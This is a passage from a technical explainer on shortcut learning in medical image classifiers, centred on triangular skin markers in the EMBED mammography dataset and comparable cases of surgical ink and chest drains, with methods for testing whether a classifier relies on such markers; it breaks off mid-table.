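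Schueppert and colleagues do not investigate why circles are not more common among abnormal images, so any explanation is conjecture. Staff can mark a mole at any appointment, including a routine screening, so circles are not limited to women with symptoms. A spot compression view shows only a small part of the breast and would leave out a mole elsewhere, so circles would be scarce on the views that are most often non-negative. Circles may also keep radiologists from reporting moles as masses, by showing them that a round shadow is a mole. Differences between Emory's four hospitals could contribute too, if the ones that mark moles most carefully also see more healthy women. On the other hand, some radiologists may record a marked mole as a benign finding, BI-RADS 2, which would make the image non-negative.

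Rasal and colleagues describe both triangles and circles as spuriously associated with cancer. The counts support an association only for triangles, and it is with the non-negative label, not with cancer. Rasal and colleagues also describe the 22,012 hand-labelled images as affected by artefacts, but Schueppert and colleagues assigned only 9,442 artefact labels to them, so at least 57% of the images have no artefact.

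### From the whole dataset to the training images

The counts include C-view images and spot compression views, which Schueppert and colleagues removed before training their cancer classifier. The association the classifier could learn from is therefore not exactly the one in the table, and they do not publish separate counts for the images they kept.

Spot compression is the larger concern, because the categories overlap. The artefact rows and the no-artefact row for normal images add up to 303,754, which is 2,338 more than the number of normal images. For non-negative images the excess is 5,072, although there are only a third as many of them. Each extra tag comes from an image with more than one artefact. The published table doesn't show which artefacts occur together, but a triangle with spot compression is a likely pair, since staff often use both to examine a lump.

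Spot compression can explain only part of the association with triangles. In the worst case, all 5,072 extra tags in the non-negative class come from triangles on spot compression views, and no normal image has both a triangle and spot compression. Removing the spot compression views would then leave 2,405 non-negative and 3,769 normal images with a triangle. Of these, 39% would be non-negative, compared with 19.1% of all the remaining images, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 6.2 to 2.7. The association in the images used for training may therefore be less than half as strong as the table suggests.

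No similar limit is available for the C-view images, which make up 24% of the public release. When an exam includes both a 2D and a C-view image of the same breast from the same angle, one marker can count twice. The table also counts images, not women. A marked breast normally appears in at least two views, and a woman with a mole may come back every year. The 11,246 triangle images therefore come from far fewer than 11,246 women, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result.

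Markers can also be missing from some views of a marked breast. Nwamuo and colleagues, who used skin markers to locate each lump, had to exclude lumps whose marker was visible in only one view. In EMBED, the view without a visible marker would count as unmarked but have the same label as the marked view, which slightly weakens the measured association.

Schueppert and colleagues have released their hand labels, their code and the detector's predictions for all 398,458 images. A developer can use these to repeat the count on just the images chosen for training, or to count women or breasts instead of images.

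Repeating the count with pathology results would also show how strongly triangles are associated with proven cancer in EMBED, which the table does not. The BCSC figures allow a rough guess. Of the lump exams that Nyante and colleagues studied, 19% ended in BI-RADS 4 or 5 and 9% in BI-RADS 3, but only 7% were followed by cancer within a year. If Emory's patients are similar, more than half of the non-negative images with a triangle show nothing worse than a benign finding, and perhaps one marked exam in fourteen involves cancer.

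A triangle is a less reliable sign of cancer than of a non-negative label, but the relative increase in probability could be larger for cancer. The non-negative share is 3.6 times as high for images with a triangle as for images with no artefact, while the cancer rate is about twelve times as high for lump exams as for routine screening. This comparison is rough because the ratios come from different populations and have different baselines, but it suggests that the marker would still help a classifier predict the label if biopsy results replaced BI-RADS labels.

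## How a classifier learns to use a marker

A network starts training with no rule about triangles and learns one because it makes the network's scores fit the training labels better. In each of many thousands of training steps, the network scores a batch of images, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For yes-or-no labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a positive image with score p and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The formula contains only scores and labels, so training makes the network rely more on any feature that lowers the loss, whether it is a tumour or a sticker.

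### A model that sees only the marker

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that makes this visible in numbers. It adds a weight for each feature to a starting value. The sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and the model converts it into a probability. Suppose the only feature is the marker. In EMBED the log-odds that an image is non-negative start at ln(97,042 / 301,416), or −1.13, and each marker adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

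| Image | Starting log-odds | Marker adds | Probability of non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker unknown | −1.13 | 0 | 24.4% |
| Triangle marker | −1.13 | +1.82 | 66.5% |
| Circle marker | −1.13 | −0.36 | 18.4% |

Training adjusts the triangle's weight to reduce the loss. If the weight starts at zero, every image scores 0.244. Raising the score of images with a triangle to 0.665 cuts the loss on each non-negative one from 1.41 to 0.41 and increases it on each normal one from 0.28 to 1.09. Non-negative images outnumber normal ones two to one in this group, so the group's average loss falls from 1.03 to 0.64. The weight settles there because any further increase would add more loss on the normal images than it removed on the others. The loss over the whole dataset falls by only about 2%, because few images have a triangle, but that is enough to determine the weight.

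Software that fits the regression to the triangle alone gives a slightly different starting value, −1.20, and weight, +1.89, because its starting value describes images without a triangle instead of all images. The probability for a marked image is still 66.5%, but an unmarked image gets 23.1%, a little below the average, so the absence of a triangle slightly lowers the probability. The weight would be smaller without the spot compression views, which Schueppert and colleagues left out of their cancer classifier's training data. At a likelihood ratio of 2.7, the lowest consistent with their counts, the triangle would add 0.99.

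### What changes when the model also sees tissue

A real network has the tissue to go on as well, and the two kinds of evidence overlap, since many triangles sit over a mass that is visible on the X-ray. Here is an invented set of 4,000 images in which the triangle's overall likelihood ratio is again 6.2:

| Image shows | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and triangle | 60 | 10 | 86% |
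| Mass, no triangle | 340 | 190 | 64% |
| Triangle, no mass | 18 | 28 | 39% |
| Neither | 582 | 2,772 | 17% |

Among images with a visible mass, 15% of the positives (60 of 400) and 5% of the negatives (10 of 200) have a triangle. Among images without a mass, 3% of the positives and 1% of the negatives have one. The ratio is 3 in both groups. Once the model takes the mass into account, a triangle multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 6.2, and its weight drops from 1.82 to about 1.10. The rest of the original weight came from the marker standing in for the mass. If the visible mass explained the whole association, the weight would drop to zero.

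The triangle's weight therefore depends on how well the network recognises masses. If the network can't yet tell a mass from dense tissue, it is like the marker-only model, and training tends to give the triangle the full weight of 1.82. Better tissue features reduce the weight, but not to zero in this example, because the woman may have felt something that the X-ray doesn't show. With the full weight, images with a triangle and no visible mass score 39% instead of 17%, although most of them are negative.

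### From separate failures to a general account

Researchers had long known of classifiers that succeeded for the wrong reason, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these cases as one general problem, shortcut learning. In one case similar to the skin marker, a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to recognise each hospital, for example by a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

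Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A small network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed. The training images fitted at least three rules (shape, location and number of white pixels), and nothing in them indicated which rule was intended. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network would not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere. That same property helps a convolutional network detect skin markers, since one filter can find a triangle wherever staff tape it.

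Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that predicts the label. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly but one was much simpler than the rest. The networks used only that one, even when there were 249 complex alternatives. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the AUC from 1.0 to 0.5, while scrambling all the others had no effect. The networks were able to learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was removed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for small networks on data that a linear rule can separate.

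A triangle is far from a perfect predictor, since most non-negative images don't have one. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) covers a closer case, in which the simple feature is informative for only some of the images. The networks used the simple feature for those images and the complex features for the rest, much like a decision tree that tests the simple feature first. This suggests that a mammogram classifier could assess tissue competently in most women but give too much weight to the triangle in the few who have one.

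In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Earlier work had often mixed the two. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted as bias only the model's excess reliance on the more available feature. Linear models showed almost no bias. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer were biased, and adding layers increased the bias. When the less predictive feature was sufficiently easier to extract, networks relied on it more than on the other feature, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time.

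Their image experiment used a ResNet-18, the same design as Schueppert and colleagues' cancer classifier. The two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the network tended to rely on the colour of the larger object even when it was less predictive. A skin marker is small, so this result does not apply to it directly. But their definition of availability also includes a feature's strength relative to its surroundings, which gives a triangular marker a clear advantage.

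### What makes a triangle easy to learn

A triangular marker is close to pure white on a grey background, so its edges produce large filter outputs. Its shape hardly varies within a hospital, whereas tumours may be round, irregular or star-shaped, and may blend into dense tissue. A network can therefore learn to recognise markers from few examples but needs many to learn to recognise tumours. Schueppert and colleagues' artefact detector shows that a standard network can learn to recognise markers.

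Developers also shrink mammograms to fit them into memory, which preserves the marker better than small signs of cancer. If an image 24 cm tall is reduced to 192 pixels, each pixel covers 1.25 mm. A 10 mm triangular marker is still eight pixels wide, but a speck of calcium half a millimetre across, which can be an early sign of cancer, is less than half a pixel wide and may vanish. Benchmark scores don't always fall when such detail is lost. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) shows an AUC of 0.91 on a skin-lesion dataset for images 224 pixels wide and the same AUC at 28 pixels.

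Pretraining may also contribute to a classifier's use of markers. Schueppert and colleagues started their classifier from weights learned on everyday photographs. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on chest images in which networks pretrained on everyday photographs were more affected by shortcuts than networks pretrained on medical images, although both scored about the same.

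Each mammogram has a single label for the whole image. The loss is the same whether the network bases its prediction on the mass, the sticker or a corner of the film, so training doesn't push it to use the regions a radiologist would examine. Sourget and colleagues tested a network trained to detect fluid around the lungs on PadChest, a set of chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.86 with the lungs blacked out and 0.47, no better than guessing, with only the lungs visible. The AUC was 0.91 when they kept a rectangle around the lungs, so some of the useful evidence may have been just outside the lung outline.

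### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing. This shows whether a network has memorised its training images, but not whether it has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well in both parts. A random quarter of EMBED's images would contain about 2,800 with a triangle, of which about 1,870 would be non-negative. If a classifier had learned from the training set that 66.5% of images with a triangle are non-negative, about the same percentage would hold in the test set. Keeping each patient's images in the same part is good practice for other reasons, but it doesn't expose the shortcut, since the same staff marked both groups of women by the same protocol. More data from the same hospitals only makes the estimate of the marker's weight more precise.

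Tests on data from other sources are more revealing. The PadChest network had an AUC for fluid of at least 0.85 on held-out images from its own dataset, but only 0.72 on ChestX-ray14, another public dataset. A drop like this is a reason to look for shortcuts, but it does not prove there is one, because patients, scanners and labelling also differ between datasets.

Mixing exams from several sources before splitting them at random can make the problem worse. Tsue and colleagues trained a mammogram classifier on American and British exams together. Its AUC was 0.945 on the combined test set but only 0.838 and 0.892 on the two parts. Cancer was much more common in the British exams, so a classifier could correctly rank many pairs of exams with and without cancer just by recognising the country. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini,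 Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of clue to an exam's source.

### Surgical ink in skin-lesion images

Dermatologists often mark the skin beside a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a proprietary network. The network was approved in Europe as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the ink out of the images by hand.

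| Images of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised false alarms from 17 to 58 of the 107 benign moles. Each mole was compared with itself, with and without ink, so the difference cannot come from sicker patients being the ones with ink. A comparison of women with and without triangles does not rule out that explanation. The network did better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network's training images showed ink mostly beside melanomas, but this is conjecture because the training data are not public.

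Later experiments support this explanation. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) could not obtain the original network, so they created a similar bias in a public dataset by deleting benign images that showed ink and duplicating malignant ones that did. Their network made the same kind of error on Winkler and colleagues' paired images, and training methods designed to suppress its use of ink reduced that error.

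The direction of the error also depends on the training data. Bissoto summarises results from an international competition (Combalia, Carrera and colleagues, 2022) in which classifiers recognised 70% of melanomas on average but only 53% of those with pen markings. Ink in that training set was more common beside actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma, so it lowered the scores for melanoma.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied coloured calibration stickers, which appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 images of benign lesions they used (46%) and in none of the 2,506 images of malignant ones. When they pasted stickers into malignant images, their classifier classified significantly more of those images as benign. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*,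 used an image generator to add one artefact at a time and found that classifiers were most sensitive to ink, rulers and stickers.

### Chest drains in X-rays for collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. The common treatment is a drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a dataset of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

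A chest drain was present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, but the overall AUC of 0.87 matched the published standard and did not show this gap. The network did worst on the patients who needed it, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a drained one is usually under control.

This design is weaker than the ink study's, since the cases with and without a drain were different patients and some collapses are easier to see than others. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provided stronger evidence by comparing the network's scores across two datasets. Scores were higher when a drain was present, both in men and women and in images with and without a pneumothorax. A remaining problem is that some positive labels in ChestX-ray14 are on treated patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical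 Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this affects how to interpret the share of cases a model finds in that dataset, and repeats its main test on another dataset in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

### Is a triangle legitimate evidence?

Researchers usually call such features spurious. *Shortcuts Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2023), a review co-written by several of EMBED's creators, applies the word to chest tubes and to the markers on portable X-rays. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reserves it for features with no causal relation to the task.

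That test isn't conclusive for triangles. Doctors insert a drain after they have found the pneumothorax, so the drain can't help anyone find the pneumothorax. But a triangle goes on before the diagnosis because a woman felt something, which is sometimes a cancer. In those women, the cancer causes both the triangle and the white mass on the mammogram.

There is a reasonable argument for letting a classifier use the triangle that marks a lump. Cancer is much more common in women with a lump, and radiologists also take lumps into account. Hermann and colleagues point out that when two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree. In the invented set of 4,000 images, the correct probability of cancer for an image with a triangle but no mass is 39%. A classifier that ignored the triangle would give those women less accurate probabilities. Geirhos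 and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

One objection to relying on the marker is that its information doesn't come from the tissue. A hospital that buys a classifier as a second opinion on the X-ray gets a score that partly repeats what the radiographer recorded by placing the marker. The marker also doesn't help distinguish between women who all have a triangle. It raises the scores of the 28 negative images as much as those of the 18 positive ones, so the classifier still has to use the tissue to tell a cyst from a cancer.

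A more serious problem is that hospitals mark lumps differently. Many facilities in the trade surveys used shapes other than a triangle, and a new protocol could change a hospital's practice at any time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing a causal graph and adding an arrow to everything that can change from one hospital to the next. Here, an arrow would run from "marking protocol" to the triangle. The appearance of a tumour also varies with the scanner and its software, but it does not depend on the marking protocol.

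The last objection is that the radiologist usually knows about the lump already and may count it twice. Suppose she assumes the classifier's 39% is based only on the tissue, and triples the odds to account for the lump. She gets 66%, but the triangle had already raised the 39% to reflect the lump. She could correct for this if she knew how much the triangle had added, but she can't work that out from a single score.

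This objection does not apply if no radiologist combines the score with the patient's history, for instance when a classifier sorts exams by itself, but the score still depends on local habit. Both objections apply to a classifier that assists a radiologist, and the case against relying on the triangle is then stronger than the case for it. A developer who wants the score to reflect the lump can record its presence as a separate yes-or-no input from the intake form. That input means the same thing whatever shape the staff tape to the skin, and the radiologist can see that the score already includes it.

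## Testing whether a classifier relies on markers

A developer who suspects that a classifier uses triangle markers can start by comparing its results on images with and without them. This needs no new images, but it shows only whether scores are associated with markers. To find out whether a marker affects the score, the developer has to add or remove the marker while leaving the breast unchanged.

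### Results for images with each artefact

Schueppert and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate normal images from non-negative ones. They kept images of female patients with a valid breast density assessment and excluded spot compression and C-view images. They used 67.5% of the remaining images for training, 7.5% for validation and 25% for testing. With the same selection of images, they trained a second ResNet-18 to sort breasts into four density classes.

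| Test images | AUC, normal against non-negative | Balanced accuracy, density |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| No artefact | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Circle marker | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Triangle marker | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Implant | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Support device | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The AUC was lower for images with triangles than for images with circles or no artefact. At the threshold where sensitivity and specificity were equal over the whole test set, specificity was "extremely low" for images with triangles. It was also substantially lower for images with implants and support devices.

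Low specificity in a subgroup does not by itself show that the classifier treats the subgroup's defining feature as a sign of abnormality. In EMBED, only 19% of implant images are non-negative, about the same as for images with no artefact, so using implants to predict abnormality would not have helped the classifier. Its specificity was still lower on implant images, perhaps because an implant displaces tissue and makes the image unlike most of the training set.

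The density results suggest that triangles affect classifiers differently from implants. Implants hurt performance on both tasks, but triangles lowered density accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.78, so a triangle doesn't seem to make an image hard for a network in general. Circles had no harmful effect on either task, so a small white object on the skin doesn't seem to either. Triangles differ in their association with lumps and non-negative labels. This is consistent with the classifier using triangles as a shortcut, but also with women with lumps being harder to classify.

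The lower AUC is unlikely to be due to chance, although Schueppert and colleagues give no margins of error. Their published table implies that the test set contains at least roughly 450 non-negative and 700 normal images with triangles. With those minimum counts, the usual standard error formula gives a margin of about 0.03 either way. The true margin is somewhat wider, because many of the images are of the same women.

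### What a marker bonus does to specificity and AUC

A worked example helps to separate the low specificity from the low AUC. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve among normal images and a second bell curve, equally wide but with a higher mean, among non-negative images. Tsue and colleagues derive the AUC for this case:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUC of 0.86 corresponds to a d of 1.53. At a threshold halfway between the means, sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(0.76), or 78%.

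Now suppose that the classifier adds one standard deviation to the score of every image with a triangle, while the threshold stays the same. Specificity among these images falls to Φ(0.76 − 1), or 41%, and sensitivity rises to Φ(0.76 + 1), or 96%. Their AUC is still 0.86, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

A constant bonus can therefore explain the low specificity that Schueppert and colleagues found, but not the fall in AUC from 0.86 to 0.79. At an AUC of 0.79, the scores of normal and non-negative images are only 1.14 standard deviations apart, so they must be closer together when there is a triangle. The marker could have this effect if it raised the scores of normal images more than those of non-negative ones, for instance because the network gave less weight to the tissue whenever it detected a triangle.

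The images could also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the marker. When a woman has a lump, the radiologist often has spot compression views and an ultrasound, so the BI-RADS category may reflect findings that the standard views don't show. Women with lumps are also younger on average, and younger women tend to have denser breasts, in which a mass is harder to see.

Low specificity doesn't prove an error either. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the share of images that are positive, so that 60% of the images scoring 0.6 are positive. Such a classifier would give higher scores to a subgroup with more positives if it could recognise that subgroup. In the bell-curve example, each standard deviation of score corresponds to 1.53 in log-odds, so a marker should raise the score by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio divided by 1.53, measured in standard deviations.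 This assumes that the marker's information doesn't overlap with the tissue's.

| Likelihood ratio of a triangle | Justified bonus, in standard deviations | Specificity with a triangle | Sensitivity with a triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 2.7 (lowest estimate without spot compression) | 0.65 | 55% | 92% |
| 6.2 (all EMBED images) | 1.19 | 33% | 97% |

A classifier that gave the triangle exactly the weight that EMBED's labels justify would falsely flag about half to two-thirds of the normal images with a triangle. Its scores would be accurate for Emory's patients, so a calibration check on Emory's images would not reveal that the scores would be misleading at a hospital that marked lumps differently.

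### Four checks on existing scores

Tsue and colleagues propose four checks for a shortcut. They applied the checks to a classifier trained on exams from the US and the UK, where the suspected shortcut was the country an exam came from. A developer can apply the same checks to triangular skin markers without editing any images.

The developer compares how common the positive label is among exams with and without the attribute. In the test set, cancer was present in 31.4% of the British screening exams and 0.9% of the American ones. Without such a difference, a network is unlikely to learn the shortcut.

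The developer compares score distributions across values of the attribute, separately for positive and negative cases, because a group with more cancers should score higher on average. British exams scored higher than American ones both among women with cancer and among women without it. Tsue and colleagues summarise the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A shift of one standard deviation between two otherwise identical normal distributions gives 0.38.

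**Aligned and conflicting cases.** A developer can test whether a classifier relies on an attribute, such as the country an exam comes from, by building two test sets. In the bias-aligned set, the attribute points to the correct answer: every exam with cancer is British and every cancer-free exam is American. The bias-conflicting set reverses this pairing. The AUC was 0.367 higher on the aligned set than on the conflicting set. After retraining on balanced data, the gap was 0.092.

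For triangles, the aligned set would consist of non-negative images with a triangle and normal images without one. This comparison can reveal a constant bonus that the AUC within each subgroup misses. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the bell-curve example gives these values:

| Non-negative images | Normal images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With triangle | With triangle | 0.86 |
| Without triangle | Without triangle | 0.86 |
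| With triangle | Without triangle (aligned) | 0.96 |
| Without triangle | With triangle (conflicting) | 0.65 |

A gap can also appear when a classifier ignores markers. If the masses under triangles are larger than other findings, for example, the aligned AUC will be high. The conflicting set is more informative, because a low AUC there means that normal images with triangles score higher than many images with real findings but no triangle. Even then, the cause could be something in the tissue of women with lumps rather than the triangles.

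Two studies of chest drains show why the choice of negative images matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had drain labels only for images with a collapsed lung, so they compared cases with and without a drain against the same negatives. They found AUCs of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) divided the negatives by drain as well. They trained a simple classifier on the features of MedCLIP, an existing model trained on medical images and text, and found AUCs of 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without. If a classifier added a constant amount to the score of every image with a drain, the gap would widen in the first comparison but not in the second, where cases with a drain are compared only with negatives that also have one. The models differ too, so the choice of negatives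 accounts for an unknown part of the discrepancy.

Pedersen and colleagues also found errors in the drain labels for the negatives, which came from an automatic detector. In three of the five images they examined closely, the detector had missed a drain. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes mix the two subgroups and make a shortcut look weaker.

**Predicting the attribute.** The developer trains one model to predict the attribute from the image and another to predict it from the classifier's own features, the numbers that its last layer turns into a score. The first model shows whether the image contains the information, and the second shows whether the classifier has retained it. For example, a network could tell British from American exams with an AUC of 0.954. A logistic regression on the cancer classifier's features reached 0.872, which fell to 0.692 after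 retraining on balanced data.

However, features can contain information that has no effect on the score. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this with skin-lesion classifiers and an artificial microscope-lens artefact. One classifier was trained on images without the artefact, so it could not have learned to use it. They then examined this classifier with test sets in which the artefact was increasingly common on melanomas. A linear probe, the same kind of check as a logistic regression on features, still attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact.

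Their alternative, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's features each attribute explains after accounting for the label and the other attributes. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefact in the last two layers of the unmodified classifier, and up to 43% at the output of classifiers trained to rely on the artefact. ICON can make this distinction only for recorded attributes. In EMBED, a developer would need to label lumps and visible masses as well as triangles. Otherwise, ICON could attribute variation to the triangles that the lumps or masses explain.

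A network's features can reveal which dataset a mammogram came from even if the network was not trained to identify it. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues froze the weights of a network pretrained on mammograms and trained only a final layer to identify each exam's dataset. The resulting classifier separated three datasets almost perfectly, even though the researchers had removed the background and text and normalised the brightness. One dataset consists of scanned film, which probably made the task easier.

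They ran this test to explain an earlier result. They had added abnormal images from two of the datasets to training data from the third, a Canadian screening programme, to see whether more positive cases would improve detection of suspicious exams. Instead, the AUC on Canadian exams fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. Because all the added images were positive, a classifier could lower its training loss by recognising their source, but this didn't help on a test set from a single programme. The unfamiliar images could also have hurt performance in other ways. Still, the drop on the same test set shows that adding them harmed performance in practice, which can't be concluded just from a classifier's ability to identify the dataset an image came from.

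The AUC of 0.691 that Tsue and colleagues' view-marker model reached on American exams also measures only how much information the view markers contain. It doesn't show how much a classifier would use them when given images that also include the breast.

### Why the overall AUC can mislead

The original classifier's AUC was higher on the combined US–UK test set than on either country's exams alone, which Tsue and colleagues call the AUC paradox. This happens because many of the pairs that the AUC compares in the combined set have one exam from each country.

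Their test set has 692 cancers, of which 590 are British, and 12,781 cancer-free exams, of which 1,290 are British. These counts give the share of each kind of pair. The AUCs for the mixed pairs below follow from the published totals and the gap of 0.367:

| Exam with cancer | Exam without cancer | Share of pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | American | 77% | 0.98 |
| American | British | 1% | 0.61 |
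| British | British | 9% | 0.892 |
| American | American | 13% | 0.838 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.945 |

More than three-quarters of the pairs consist of a British exam with cancer and an American exam without it, so higher scores for British exams raise the combined AUC. A hospital in either country would never compare such a pair, so the combined AUC of 0.945 doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform in a real clinic.

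The combined AUC can also fall below the separate ones if the classifier gives higher scores to a group with few cancers. When cancer is equally common in both groups, a small bias makes almost no difference, but a large one lowers the combined AUC because it puts more pairs of cancer and non-cancer cases in the wrong order than it corrects. Tsue and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group separately or giving the groups the same share of cancers.

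Exam type produces the same effect. After the countries were balanced, the AUC was 0.903 on all American exams, but 0.861 on screening exams and 0.862 on diagnostic ones. A triangular skin marker is one of several signs of a diagnostic exam, so a classifier that recognises the marker may score higher on a test set that mixes exam types.

Triangles alone would hardly change the overall AUC. In the bell-curve example, adding one standard deviation to the score of every EMBED image with a triangle would raise the overall AUC from 0.860 to 0.865. The change is small because only about 8% of pairs contain a non-negative image with a triangle and a normal image without one. Among normal images with a triangle, however, the false alarm rate would rise from 22% to 59%.

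The scanner results also show a bias that is not visible in the overall AUC. Tsue and colleagues found no inflated AUC when they combined data from two scanner models, but the AUC was still higher on the aligned set than on the conflicting set, by 0.083 in the American data and 0.102 in the British data.

### Changing the marker and nothing else

All these comparisons involve different women, or at least different images, so a difference in scores may come from the tissue. The direct test compares scores for two versions of the same image, with and without the marker. Winkler and colleagues did this with photographs of moles by inking the skin beside the mole and taking a second picture. Repeating a mammogram would expose the woman to more radiation, and the breast would not be in exactly the same position under the paddle. Researchers therefore have to edit the image.

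Take the two women with similar breasts whose images score 0.7 with a triangle and 0.4 without. A developer erases the triangle from the first image and pastes one into the second. As a control, the developer also edits an equally large patch of ordinary tissue elsewhere in each image. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the image | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 (triangle) | 0.40 (no triangle) |
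| Triangle removed or added | 0.50 (no triangle) | 0.60 (triangle) |
| Control edit elsewhere | 0.69 (triangle) | 0.41 (no triangle) |

The triangle changes each score by 0.20, while the control edits change them by only 0.01. About two-thirds of the original difference of 0.30 therefore comes from the marker. The remaining 0.10 comes from the tissue, since the first image still scores higher when both images have a triangle or neither does. On the log-odds scale, the marker adds 0.85 to the first image's score and 0.81 to the second's. Log-odds are better for averaging over many images, because the marker changes a score less when the score is already close to 0 or 1.

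The control edit matters because a network may respond to traces of the editing, such as a blurred patch or an unnatural edge. Inserting a different object in the same place is another useful control. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020), researchers inserted rulers and black frames into skin-lesion images and compared the scores before and after. They also inserted red circles, which don't occur in the original datasets. For mammograms, pasting a circle marker where the triangle would go can show whether a classifier responds to triangles in particular or to any white object on the skin.

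That study inserted artefacts because removing them is much harder. Removing a marker requires a program to generate replacements for the pixels it covered, whereas inserting one changes only the pixels under its lines.

The crudest way to erase a marker is to cover it with a grey or black patch, but the patch is itself unusual and may change the score. This problem is called missingness bias. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid it in networks that divide an image into tiles by deleting one tile at a time from the input and recording how much the score changes. This doesn't work for a convolutional network such as ResNet-18, which needs the full grid of pixels. It is also too coarse for a skin marker. Their networks divide each image into a grid of 14 by 14 tiles, so on a mammogram 24 cm tall each tile would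 be about 17 mm tall, and deleting a 10 mm triangle would also delete the tissue around it.

Kang and colleagues then compare the influence of tiles inside and outside the region that a network should use. In some mammograms, their networks relied on chest fat outside the breast. The same comparison would not reveal reliance on a triangular marker, because staff tape it over the lump, inside the region the network should use. Heat maps of influential regions have the same weakness.

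### Edits made with image generators

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. To edit an image, a program adds some noise and then removes it while steering the result towards the desired change. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used this approach to add and remove pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, and rulers in skin-lesion images. A separate classifier that recognises the object steers the edit. The program also restores all but the most changed pixels from the original.

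To check whether the test could measure reliance, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on three training sets that differed in how strongly the object was associated with the positive label. The object appeared in all of the positive images and none of the negative ones in the first set, in 75% of the positives and 25% of the negatives in the second, and in half of each in the third. The classifiers had the same design as the one Schueppert and colleagues trained on EMBED.

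| Object | Share of positive training images with it | Mean fall in score after removal | Mean rise in score after insertion | Mean change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
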